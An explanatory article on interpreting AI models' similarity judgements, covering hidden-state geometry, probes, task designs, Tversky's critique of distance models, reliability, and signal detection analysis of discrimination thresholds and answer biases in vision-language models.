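# What AI Systems' Similarity Judgements Show About Their Internal Representations

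## What a similarity judgement can be evidence of

A similarity judgement is an answer to a question about how alike two or more things are. Psychologists have used people's similarity judgements for decades to work out how the mind organises colours, sounds, shapes and words. Researchers now ask the same kind of question of large language models, which learn mainly from text, and vision-language models (VLMs), which also receive images. A one-line prompt is enough to get an answer, but it is much harder to work out what that answer reveals about the inside of the system.

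Suppose someone shows a VLM two squares of slightly different green and asks whether they look the same, and the model answers "same". Sometimes both greens will have put the model into the same internal state. But it can also answer "same" when the two greens put it into clearly distinct states, or when it never compared the two squares.

"Look the same" here has a functional meaning, which covers how a system's internal states for two inputs relate and whether it responds to the inputs differently. This leaves open whether the system has any experience of green. It also leaves open whether the system's answer is a report on its own states, since the question was about two squares.

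### From input to answer

The similarity judgement a system reports depends on four things: how it represents each input, how it compares those representations, what criterion it applies, and how it words its answer.

In a VLM, a network called an image encoder first cuts a picture into patches and turns them into lists of numbers. The language model takes these in as tokens, the units it processes (a token of text is a word or a piece of one). The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) examines eight language models with 28 to 42 layers and 3,072 to 5,120 numbers in each hidden state. A hidden state, or a part of one, counts as an internal representation when it carries information about the input that later processing can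 use.

The encoder processes the two greens separately. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) confirmed for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B that altering one picture leaves the encoder's output for the other unchanged. Any comparison therefore has to happen inside the language model, where tokens of the second image can draw on tokens of the first through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Zhang traced much of this work to 32 attention heads, small units that each direct attention in their own way. The model scored 41% on a matching task with four options. Scrambling where those heads attended in the first picture, while holding the total amount of attention fixed, lowered the score by 17 to 18 percentage points, to about the level of guessing. The comparison is thus a separate computation, which can fail even when the model represents both colours accurately.

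A comparison yields a degree of similarity, but the system has to answer with a word. The criterion is the amount of internal difference at which the system switches from "same" to "different". The network need not have a separate part that does this, and the criterion may just describe where its answers switch. The wording comes last, at the answer position, which is the place in the token sequence from which the model produces its answer. There the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and any general preference for "yes" or "no" affects those probabilities.

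### Hidden states as arrows

A list of numbers can describe an arrow, or vector, in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers commonly treat two representations as similar when their arrows point in similar directions, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* explains. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which runs from -1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). It equals the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths.

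In a hypothetical model whose hidden states hold just two numbers, one green produces (4, 3), another green (3, 4), and a purple (4, -3). Each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity of the two greens is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. It is (16 - 9)/25 = 0.28 for the first green and the purple, and 0 for the second green and the purple.

If we define the internal difference as 1 minus the cosine, it is 0.04 for the greens. The model answers "same" with a criterion of 0.05 and "different" with a criterion of 0.03, although no hidden state has changed.

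Cosine similarity ignores length, so (8, 6) has a cosine of exactly 1 with (4, 3) even though the states differ. It is also sensitive to whatever all the states have in common. Adding 30 to every number in the example turns the first green and the purple into (34, 33) and (34, 27), which have a cosine above 0.99. Similarly, the hidden states of real networks tend to lie within a narrow cone. For this reason, Schiekiera and colleagues subtract the average vector before making any comparisons.

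A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off the hidden states. In the toy model, a probe could simply check whether the first number is larger than the second. That rule separates the two greens every time, even when the model answers "same". But a successful probe shows only that the information is in the hidden states. In the matching task above, Zhang's probe at the answer position of Qwen3-VL-8B picked the right option 64% of the time, compared with 41% for the model itself. Yet deleting or amplifying the part of the hidden state that the probe relied on changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the model's answer did not use the signal the probe had found.

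### Explanations of "same"

If both greens produce (4, 3), the model represents them with the same state, and no later step can recover the difference, even if someone rephrases the question. A person without colour vision is in roughly the same position when looking at two equally bright hues. This is the only reading of "same" on which the system does not distinguish the greens at all, and it is the one people tend to assume.

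The greens may instead have distinct states that are too close together to meet the criterion for "different", as with (3, 4) and (4, 3) above. The model might then answer "different" to a stricter question. Measuring thresholds is a way to investigate such cases. States this close together can also lead a model to judge A the same as B and B the same as C, but A different from C.

Alternatively, the model may have two usable representations but never properly compare them. Zhang found something similar in a task that involved matching a marked point on an object in one photograph with the corresponding point on another object of the same kind in a second photograph. In three models, a readout taken directly from the image tokens at the relevant points beat a probe at the answer position by 14 to 26 percentage points. The match was recoverable from the image tokens, but the comparison was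 weak and its result did not reach the answer position. The task used four-way choices rather than same/different questions, so applying the finding to the two greens requires some extrapolation. Still, a model that has to answer "same" or "different" could answer "same" even if its comparison step produced no result.

The remaining explanation is that the model compares colour names rather than the colours themselves. It labels both squares "green" and answers "same" because the labels match. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed VLMs 957 plain colour samples and asked them to name each one. "Green" was the most frequent of the names that all the models shared, and in every model it covered the widest range of hues. One model, GLM4.1V, labelled a whole strip of visibly different blues "blue". A system that compared names like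 these would miss differences that its image encoder might well preserve.

Researchers disagree about how often VLMs work this way. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, argue that models match things by label whenever a label is available. When they let the small model Qwen3-VL-2B reason in text before answering, it matched common shapes such as stars and circles correctly 97% of the time, but random squiggles only 27% of the time, barely above chance. They also report that the model's hidden states contain far more information about the squiggles than its answers reflect, and they attribute this gap to the missing names. Zhang disputes that explanation. With a probe restricted to the answer position, names raised both probe and answer accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B, but the gap between the two was almost the same for nameable and nameless shapes, differing by 1.8 points. The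 findings are partly compatible, since both show that names help, but Zhang's result suggests that missing names are not what keeps encoded information out of the answer.

Names also influence people's similarity judgements. Zettersten, Suffill and Lupyan found in *Nameability affects subjective and objective measures of visual similarity* that the labels people give to shapes predict how similar those shapes are for them, both in ratings and on objective tasks.

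A model can judge how similar two colours are using only what it learned from text. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe work in which GPT-4 rated the similarity of colours. Plotted in two dimensions, its ratings resembled the human colour wheel, although the model had no direct experience of colour. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses human perceptual colour space to measure how much of this structure language alone produces. Vision language models (VLMs) can also draw on images. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three VLMs encode an object's colour and shape along separate directions in their hidden states. A VLM's judgement of how similar two greens are could therefore draw on either source, and the judgement alone does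 not show which.

### "Different" without a relevant difference

A model can answer "different" without registering a difference, so that answer is no safer as evidence than the other one. A model that guesses between two words will produce "different" about half the time, and a model with a fixed preference may produce it nearly always.

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) reported the second kind of behaviour in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*. They showed models pairs of printed or handwritten characters and asked whether rotating the first image could give the second. On printed letters, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered "No" for every pair of different letters, but it also answered "No" for about 98% of the pairs in which the second image was a rotated copy of the first. Yet the model's image encoder gave similar representations to characters and their slightly rotated copies,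 and the similarity held up fairly well at larger angles. A rotated letter is a different picture, so some internal difference certainly existed, but the "No" did not track whether the two letters were different, which is what the question depended on. Stronger models made the same mistake less often. GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of the rotated pairs of handwritten characters, and Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised 55%.

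Judgements also depend on how the question is worded. Qiu and colleagues report higher accuracy when they asked whether two images contained the same object than when they asked whether one was a rotated variant of the other. Part of the problem is that "alike" is incomplete until someone specifies in what respect. Two greens, for example, can have the same hue but differ in brightness. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner argued in *Respects for Similarity* (1993) that when people compare two things, the act of comparing helps determine which respects they use. If models work at all like this, part of what a judgement reflects arises only when the model compares the two inputs, and studying either representation alone would not reveal it.

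Order of presentation is another source of spurious differences. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, so if swapping the green squares flips the answer, a fixed distance between two fixed states cannot fully explain it. In most current language models, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the state for the second square can depend on the first square but not the other way round. Swapping the squares may therefore change the representations as well as the comparison.

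### Studying relations instead of states

Psychologists faced all of these ambiguities without being able to inspect internal representations. The American psychologist Roger Shepard offered a way to make progress. The internal representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light. Shepard called this kind of correspondence second-order isomorphism. As *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* explains, it holds between the relations among things in the world and the relations among their internal representations.

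Turning all three arrows in the toy model by 90 degrees changes the greens to (-3, 4) and (-4, 3) and the purple to (3, 4). Every hidden state has changed, but the three cosine similarities are still 0.96, 0.28 and 0. Someone who knew only the similarities could reconstruct the arrangement of the colours, but not the numbers that encoded them.

A researcher collects similarity ratings for many pairs of items, arranges them in a table, and uses multidimensional scaling, which places the items on a map so that similar ones lie close together. Human colour ratings produce the colour wheel. Ratings of musical pitch produce a helix, because listeners hear tones an octave apart as alike. Neuroscientists extended the approach to brain recordings and called it representational similarity analysis (RSA), which *The topology of representational geometry* traces back to Shepard's work with Susan Chipman.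 It has been successful there. According to *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, stimuli that people experience as similar tend to evoke similar patterns of neural activity.

The inference from ratings to representations has had critics from early on. Ku and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human similarity judgements break rules that any true distance must obey, such as symmetry. If he is right, a map of distances can at best approximate the representations behind the ratings. Nor can we tell from a pattern of similarities how it arose. People's judgements and GPT-4's both arrange colours in a wheel, but people's come from seeing colours and GPT-4's come mostly from text.

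### Repeatability and validity

Asking the same question again is the easiest way to check a judgement, but its value is easy to overrate because it tests only repeatability, which is whether the model gives the same answer each time. A judgement is valid as evidence of the model's internal state if it changes when the relevant representations change and otherwise stays the same. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's "No" to rotated letters is highly repeatable but has almost no validity as evidence of which letters its encoder represents as similar.

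In a colour-naming study, Gomez-Villa and colleagues asked each model about each sample 100 times. GLM4.1V had 24 colour names that it gave to at least one sample all 100 times, while Qwen2.5 had only two. Yet GLM4.1V labelled a whole range of blues "blue", whereas Qwen2.5 told light blue from dark blue. GLM4.1V may have been more consistent partly because it drew coarser distinctions. Inconsistent answers can also be informative, since a model whose answers split 60 to 40 on two greens may be close to its criterion.

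Researchers can test the validity of a language model's similarity judgements by comparing them with its hidden states if its weights are published. Schiekiera and colleagues did this with eight models, giving each the same 5,000 nouns in two tasks. The similarities derived from the models' answers agreed substantially better with their hidden states when the models picked the two most related words from a list of 16 than when they freely produced associations. Since the models and nouns were the same in both tasks, validity depends on the task as well as the system. Many of the leading models are closed, however, so outside researchers see only their answers, roughly as Shepard did with human subjects.

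## How to ask for similarity judgements

Researchers ask for similarity judgements in five main ways. The table shows how many questions each method would need to cover 1,000 items completely, excluding repeats and reversed orders. Methods that ask about three items at a time would need hundreds of millions of questions, so researchers ask only a sample of them and fit a map to the answers.

| Task | Example question | What one answer gives | Questions for 1,000 items |
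|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How similar are A and B, from 0 to 1? | A degree of similarity | 499,500 |
| Same/different | Are A and B the same? | Which side of the criterion the pair falls on | 499,500 |
| Forced choice | Is B or C more like A? | The order of two similarities | 498,501,000 |
| Odd-one-out | Which of A, B and C is least like the others? | The closest of three pairs | 166,167,000 |
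| Closest match | Which item on this list is most like A? | The top of A's ranking | 1,000 |

### Biases of the tasks

Ratings give the most information per question, and they are affordable. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, put the cost of a million ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around $160. But a rating of 0.7 means little unless we know how the rater uses the scale. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, describes an experiment in which people rated string instruments as more alike when the set also included a clarinet. Part of the increase may have come from a tendency to give any set of pairs the same average rating. A model that is given each pair in a separate prompt cannot adjust its ratings to the set, but it may still use mostly a few round numbers, which would leave many pairs tied.

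Same/different questions work well for small differences, where similarity ratings would cluster at the top of the scale. Each answer is only one of two words, so a researcher needs many repeats or the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. The main risk is that the model gives a default answer, like Qwen2.5-VL-7B's "No" to rotated letters. Researchers can detect this by including identical pairs and obviously different pairs. A model that answers "same" for 90% of the identical pairs and 85% of the different ones is barely responding to the inputs.

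A forced choice removes both the scale and the criterion, since the model has to choose one candidate. But the model may favour a particular position or option letter, such as the first candidate or "A", regardless of which candidate is there, so researchers need to rotate the candidates through the positions and letters. Marjieh and colleagues avoided letters in one task by having the model reply with the number it chose.

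Similarity judgements also depend on which options are offered. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Tversky argued that people group the options, and that the grouping makes some features more important. Poland pairs with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden, but Norway pairs with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary. Asking which pair is more different can also produce the same answer as asking which is more similar. Most people chose East and West Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and most of another group chose the two Germanys as the more different pair. Tversky concluded that people give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity than when they judge difference.

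Odd-one-out questions use this kind of context, because the third item suggests what to compare. They also work without the word "similar". But the system has to pick an item even when all three are unrelated, and its answer doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary.

Asking for the closest match takes by far the least work, but it doesn't show how the other items rank, and it favours prominent items. Tversky notes that people asked for an associate of "leopard" say "tiger" more often than people asked for an associate of "tiger" say "leopard". A model could likewise give one common item as the closest match for dozens of others.

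Giving a model two similarity tasks on the same items is a useful way to check whether its judgements are consistent. *TrustJudge* (2025), which studies language models that grade texts, counts a conflict whenever a model's scores and its direct choices disagree. The same check can be applied to similarity. If a model rates the similarity of A and B at 0.8 and that of A and C at 0.6, but then picks C as closer to A, at least one of the tasks is measuring something besides a fixed similarity.

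### Scoring the answers

A researcher who can see the model's probabilities at the answer position can get a graded score from a single question. Suppose "same" gets 0.55, "different" gets 0.35 and other words share the rest. The score for "same" is then 0.55/(0.55 + 0.35), or 0.61. For a rating from 1 to 5, the score is the average rating weighted by probability, so probabilities of 0.3 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.2 for a 5 give 3.9. This method is awkward to use when an answer such as "0.85" takes several tokens, or when the model reasons in text first, because the probabilities then depend on what the model has already written.

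The alternative is to sample the answer repeatedly and count the responses. This also works with closed models, but it is less precise. If 60 of 100 samples are "same", the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

The temperature setting controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so a model that gives "same" a probability of 0.55 and one that gives it 0.99 will both answer "same" every time. Repeating the question at this setting cannot establish that the answer is valid, because a default answer would recur as consistently as an informative one.

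Marjieh and colleagues ran their main task at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.79 for Mixtral-8x22B to 0.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The overall pattern therefore held under some randomness, but both runs used the same wording of the question.

Raising the temperature does not make repeated runs of one model a substitute for a sample of people. In *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, Ogg and Wolmetz (2024) had GPT models rate the similarity of pairs of words and images from 0 to 100 at temperature 1.0, and gave each run a different title and surname to simulate a participant. GPT-4's averaged word ratings correlated 0.70 with people's, compared with 0.46 for GPT-3.5, but its simulated participants differed from one another much less than people do.

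### Tversky's objection to distances

Tversky's objection to treating dissimilarity as distance concerns three rules:

- **Minimality:** the distance from an item to itself is zero, and no other distance is smaller.
- **Symmetry:** the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a.
- **Triangle inequality:** the direct distance from a to c is never longer than the route through b.

Tversky considered the first doubtful for human judgements, the second false and the third unconvincing.

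In the best-known example, which concerns symmetry, 66 of 69 people preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Tversky then had two groups of 77 people rate 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, and the ratings averaged higher when the less prominent country came first. As for minimality, people do not call every pair of identical items "same" equally often. Tversky's example against the triangle inequality was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location and Cuba is similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly similar.

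Tversky proposed representing things as sets of features instead of points on a map. In this contrast model, the similarity of a to b is θ × (shared features) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has), with each set of features weighted by its salience. People focus on the subject of the comparison, so α is larger than β. If someone knows four features of North Korea and ten of China, all equally salient and three of them shared, then with θ = 1, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 2.0, but the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 2.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

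Most defenders of spatial models kept the map and added to it. *A Quantum Geometric Framework for Modeling Color Similarity Judgments* (Epping, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) reviews several of these replies. Krumhansl proposed that similarity also depends on how crowded the region around each item is. Corter (1987) tested this in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis* by adding near-copies of particular items. Crowding had no effect in three experiments with ratings or in two with same/different confusions, and mattered only when people had to identify single items. Ashby and Perrin replaced points with spread-out distributions, so that a poorly known country covers a wider region. Epping and colleagues favour a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. It compares two items by projecting onto one and then the other, and the result depends on the order.

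Nosofsky's reply is the most relevant to AI systems. As Johannesson (1997) explains in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, Nosofsky's model combines a symmetric similarity with a separate bias for each item. If something like this is true of a network, its internal arrangement of items could be symmetric even though its answers are not. The model's weakness is that free biases can fit an asymmetry in either direction.

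The triangle inequality is easier to defend. Corter notes that ratings alone cannot refute it, because their zero point is arbitrary. If the dissimilarities are 2 for Jamaica and Cuba, 3 for Cuba and Russia and 9 for Jamaica and Russia, the rule fails because 9 is more than 2 + 3. Adding 4 to each gives 6, 7 and 13, and the rule holds.

Asymmetries can also be small. Epping and colleagues had 40 people rate the similarity of pairs of nine colours, with each pair shown in both orders. Order affected the ratings for six of the 36 pairs, and for only two after correction for the number of comparisons. Tversky accepted symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings.

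### What averaging over both orders hides

Researchers often ask about each pair in both orders and average the answers. This makes sense if order only introduces a bias, such as a preference for the first option. But averaging hides any asymmetry, since ratings of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same average as two ratings of 0.7. Johannesson measures how asymmetric the data are by predicting each rating from the average of its two orders and calculating the error.

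Averaging can also combine answers to what are effectively different questions, and the result then describes neither comparison. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) reports that people sometimes rate the similarity of two relations differently when the order is reversed. Someone who reads "hairdresser : comb" before "pitcher : baseball" may think of people handling objects. In the opposite order, they may think of the pitcher as having a role in the game of baseball, and a hairdresser has no similar relation to a comb.

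It is doubtful that language models share the human asymmetry. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the country study with eight models, three wordings and four temperatures. They looked for settings in which the ratings shifted in the human direction when the two orders of a pair appeared in separate prompts, but not when both appeared in one prompt. Fewer than ten of the 96 settings qualified. At the 5% significance level they used, chance alone would produce about five significant shifts. GPT-4 qualified with only one combination of wording and temperature. All the models' answers changed with order, so researchers still need to ask in both orders, but the study is weak evidence that prominence explains the changes.

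### Numbers as quantities and as strings

Marjieh and colleagues' main experiment shows how much structure plain ratings can contain. The researchers asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1, then averaged the ratings for the two orders of each pair. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. All six treat each of these numbers as a single token, so differences in how they split up text could not affect the results.

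Numbers can be alike as quantities or as strings of digits. 199 is much closer to 200 than 100 is as a quantity, but 100 is closer as a string because turning it into 200 takes one digit change instead of three. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.

For quantities, Marjieh and colleagues used the distance 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|), which reflects people's coarser sense of large numbers. They added a tiny constant to x and y because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Apart from that constant, the distance equals 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, so it is 0.5 between 100 and 200 and 0.005 between 199 and 200.

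They converted both distances into similarities and fitted each model's ratings with a weighted sum of the two. On average, the fit explained 73% of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.73). Numerical distance alone explained 61%, and string distance alone explained 21%. These add up to more than 73% because the two distances explain some of the same variation. A fairer measure of string distance's separate contribution is the roughly 12 percentage points it added to what numerical distance already explained.

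The balance between numerical and string distance in the ratings changed with the prompt. Writing the numbers inside int(), which marks a whole number in code, raised the average R² for numerical distance to 0.65 and lowered it for string distance to 0.16. Numerical distance still explained more with str(), which marks a string, at 0.41 against 0.31 for string distance. Both distances mattered under either prompt. Changing "similar" to "closer" moved GPT-4o's ratings towards the int() pattern, but traces of string distance remained.

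The researchers trained two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states at the answer position, one to predict numerical distance and the other to predict string distance. They trained the probes on 9,500 random pairs and evaluated them on 250,000. The numerical probe's output correlated 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with string distance. The string probe's output correlated 0.65 with string distance and 0.53 with numerical distance. The two distances correlate only 0.27 with each other, so each probe's output was more correlated with the other distance than their overlap would explain. Because the answer position comes after both numbers, the probes show information about the comparison but not how the model represents each number on its own. They also do not show that the model used this information to produce its ratings.

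The last experiment tested similarity judgements in a practical decision. Given a target chemical concentration, a model had to choose the more similar of two test tubes. With a target of 331 parts per million, the options might be 231, which differs by one digit, and 357, which is much closer in quantity. Averaged over both orders of the options, Llama-3.1-8B made the digit-based choice in 37% of three-digit cases, Llama-3.1-70B in 11% and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five digits, the rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%. Llama-3.1-8B's 47% is hard to interpret because guessing would give 50%.

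These choices do not follow simply from the ratings. In the plain rating task, string distance alone had an R² of about 0.36 for GPT-4o and only 0.11 for Llama-3.1-70B, yet Llama made far more digit-based choices. The practical setting seems to have led GPT-4o to use the relevant kind of similarity. All six models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning first, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

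### Similar in what respect?

Each of the six models produced at least three different tables of similarities for the same numbers. The word "similar" did not specify in what respect to compare the numbers, and the prompt helped to settle this. Context has the same effect on people. Medin and colleagues cite a finding that people judge a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when the context is pets than when there is no context.

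People who aren't told how to judge similarity choose their own mix of criteria. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people's overall ratings of how similar two texts are depend mainly on meaning, and that form contributes separately.

Marjieh and colleagues chose the word "similar" because it is neutral and leaves the model to determine the basis of comparison. This wording is good for discovering what kinds of similarity a model uses by default, but poor for testing whether it has a particular representation, because a model could represent quantity accurately and still give ratings strongly influenced by string similarity. To test for a particular representation, the question should specify the kind of similarity.

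### Reliability and attenuation

Random variation in the answers weakens any correlation between a table of similarities and another measure. To estimate how much of the table is noise, researchers can use split-half reliability: they randomly divide the repeated judgements of each pair into two halves, build a table from each half and correlate the two tables. Each table uses only half the data, so the correlation r understates the reliability of the full set. The standard correction is 2r/(1 + r). If the two tables correlate at 0.68, the full set has a reliability of about 0.81.

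Noise then lowers correlations by a predictable amount, known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose a model's judgements have a reliability of 0.81, people's have 0.64, and the true correlation between them is 0.75. The observed correlation will be about 0.54, which is 0.75 multiplied by 0.72, the square root of 0.81 × 0.64. Even a true correlation of 1 would be observed as only about 0.72. Dividing 0.54 by 0.72 recovers the true correlation of 0.75.

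*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a real example of the effect. Language models' quality scores had a correlation of 0.418 with individual human raters' scores and 0.519 with the average of three raters, although the models' scores were the same in both comparisons. The average of three raters has a reliability of 3r/(1 + 2r), where r is the correlation between two of them, and the formula predicts an increase of this size if r is about 0.47. Two correlations are therefore comparable only when their targets are about equally noisy.

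At temperature zero, repeated answers are normally identical, so split-half reliability is 1 and the formula makes no correction, even though a different wording might have changed many of the ratings. Using different wordings in the two halves gives a more realistic estimate of reliability.

The formula also assumes that the errors are random. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that reversing the order and pooling several models as judges do not remove biases that the judges share. In its data, verbosity ratings correlated with response length at 0.87 for models and 0.44 for human raters. A shared error like this appears in both halves of the data and makes the judgements look more reliable.

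## Measuring thresholds for telling inputs apart

A single "same" answer about two greens doesn't show how far apart they must be before the model answers "different". A researcher can find out by keeping one green fixed, changing the other in small steps and asking about each pair many times. Plotting the share of "different" answers against the size of the change gives a curve that psychologists call a psychometric function. It usually starts low, climbs and levels off near 100%. The discrimination threshold, or just noticeable difference, is the change at which the curve reaches a chosen level.

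For yes/no questions, the threshold is usually set at 50%. In a forced choice between two options, guessing gives 50%, so researchers normally use 75% correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) used the 75% level for an image model that compares the correlations shown in two charts. An earlier experiment on people had defined the threshold differently, so the study recalculated the human thresholds from the original answers before comparing them with the model's. The human and model thresholds agreed closely.

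Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used the 50% level. They showed VLMs patches of visual noise at 160 levels of contrast, asked whether there was a pattern, and fitted this curve to the share of "yes" answers:

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

Here c is the contrast, α sets where the curve rises and β sets how steeply. The threshold is α × (ln 2)^(1/β), so α = 0.10 and β = 2 give a threshold of 0.083. Each patch appeared with 25 wordings of the question, and the answers of some models, especially the InternVL2.5 family, changed a good deal with the wording. The curve is always zero at zero contrast, so it can't account for a model that answers "yes" to a blank image. Such a model would get a very low threshold and appear to have excellent vision.

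### Weber's law

In the nineteenth century Ernst Heinrich Weber found that people notice a change in a lifted weight when it reaches a roughly constant proportion of the starting weight. Weber's law is usually written ΔS/S = k, where S is the starting amount, ΔS is the threshold and k is the Weber fraction. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, an observer can just tell 10 from 12 and 100 from 120. The law holds fairly well for brightness and loudness away from the extremes. It fails for the wavelength of light, so there is no reason to expect it to hold for two greens that differ in hue.

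Thresholds alone cannot show how a system spaces its internal values, because different spacings can produce thresholds that are a constant proportion of the input. This happens if the internal value is the logarithm of the input and the noise is the same everywhere. The natural logarithms of 10 and 12 differ by 0.18, as do those of 100 and 120, so the two pairs are equally easy to tell apart. It also happens if the internal values are evenly spaced but the noise grows in proportion to the value.

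### Sensitivity and criterion

An observer may answer "same" because it has only weak evidence of a difference, or because it needs a lot of evidence before answering "different". Signal detection theory separates these two causes by treating each judgement as a noisy observation followed by a rule for turning the observation into an answer. Sensitivity, written d', depends on how far apart the internal states are relative to their noise. The criterion, which is the amount of evidence needed to answer "different", is set separately.

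Suppose three items have internal values A = 0, B = 0.7 and C = 1.4. Each time an observer looks at an item, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to the item's value. The observer answers "different" when the observed values of two items are more than 1.0 apart.

Both observations add noise to the gap, so its standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. For A and C, the gap averages 1.4, which is 0.57 standard deviations above the criterion, so it exceeds the criterion 71% of the time. For two copies of the same item, the gap averages zero. The criterion is then 1.41 standard deviations away in each direction, and the gap exceeds it about 8% of the time in each direction.

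| Pair | True gap | "Different" with criterion 1.0 | "Different" with criterion 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical items | 0 | 16% | 40% |
| A and B | 0.7 | 34% | 59% |
| A and C | 1.4 | 71% | 87% |

Lowering the criterion to 0.6 raises every rate, although the internal values and the noise are unchanged. It also lowers the threshold, the gap that produces "different" half the time, from about 1.0 to about 0.5. A researcher who knew only the thresholds might conclude that the second observer had sharper representations.

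The mistake shows up in identical pairs, because the second observer calls 40% of them different. Sharper representations could raise the rate of "different" answers for A–C pairs while lowering it for identical pairs, which a change of criterion alone cannot do. If the noise fell to 0.25 and the criterion stayed at 1.0, the observer would answer "different" to 87% of A–C pairs and only 0.5% of identical ones.

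In a forced-choice task, the observer has no criterion that could shift. With the original noise of 0.5, an observer that has to pick the item with the larger value is correct 75% of the time when the values differ by 0.48.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, here the share of different pairs that the observer calls different. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of identical pairs that it calls different. The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the observer is biased against answering "different".

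For A and C, the formulas give d' = 1.57 and c = 0.22 with the criterion at 1.0, and d' = 1.41 and c = −0.44 with the criterion at 0.6. Moving the criterion should not change sensitivity, but d' drops slightly because the formulas assume normally distributed evidence, whereas a same/different rule uses the size of the gap and ignores its sign. Simple d' values for same/different answers are good enough to reveal a large bias, but small differences between them may not reflect real differences in sensitivity.

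### Biased answers from real models

In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) asked eight VLMs 670 questions about whether two things in a photograph had the same colour or material. Qwen3.5 was right about 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of the pairs that matched. InternVL3.5 did better on matching pairs (76.2%) than on differing ones (51.8%). Three quarters of the pairs differed, which helped Qwen3.5 get the highest accuracy of the eight models.

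On a test with equal numbers of each kind, the same rates would give an accuracy of 64% for InternVL3.5 and 61% for Qwen3.5. But the formulas above give Qwen3.5 the higher d', 1.22 compared with 0.76 for InternVL3.5. Qwen3.5 seems to discriminate better but have a much stronger bias, and neither accuracy figure separates the two effects.

Moving the criterion would not have eliminated all of these models' errors. Wu and Latecki also used the probabilities behind the answers to calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on the criterion. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen same pair gets a higher probability of "same" than a randomly chosen different pair. It was only 0.75, while guessing would give 0.5.

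The bias may come partly from favouring a word, such as "no", rather than from how large a difference must be before a model calls two things different. Wu and Latecki asked both whether two things were the same and whether they were different, and the answers contradicted each other on 31.4% of the questions. Dong and colleagues separate the two kinds of bias by asking each question in opposite wordings, so that "no" supports opposite conclusions. They developed this method for a different task, deciding whether using a tool is wise.

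To apply the method to similarity, suppose a model answers "yes" to "Are these different?" only when the gap is at least 1.2, but answers "no" to "Are these the same?" when the gap is at least 0.8. Its criterion is the average, 1.0, and its preference for the word "no" shifts each threshold by 0.2. In the tool task, a preference for "no" accounted for nearly all the apparent caution of four of the 16 models tested. The other 12 were still cautious after correcting for it.

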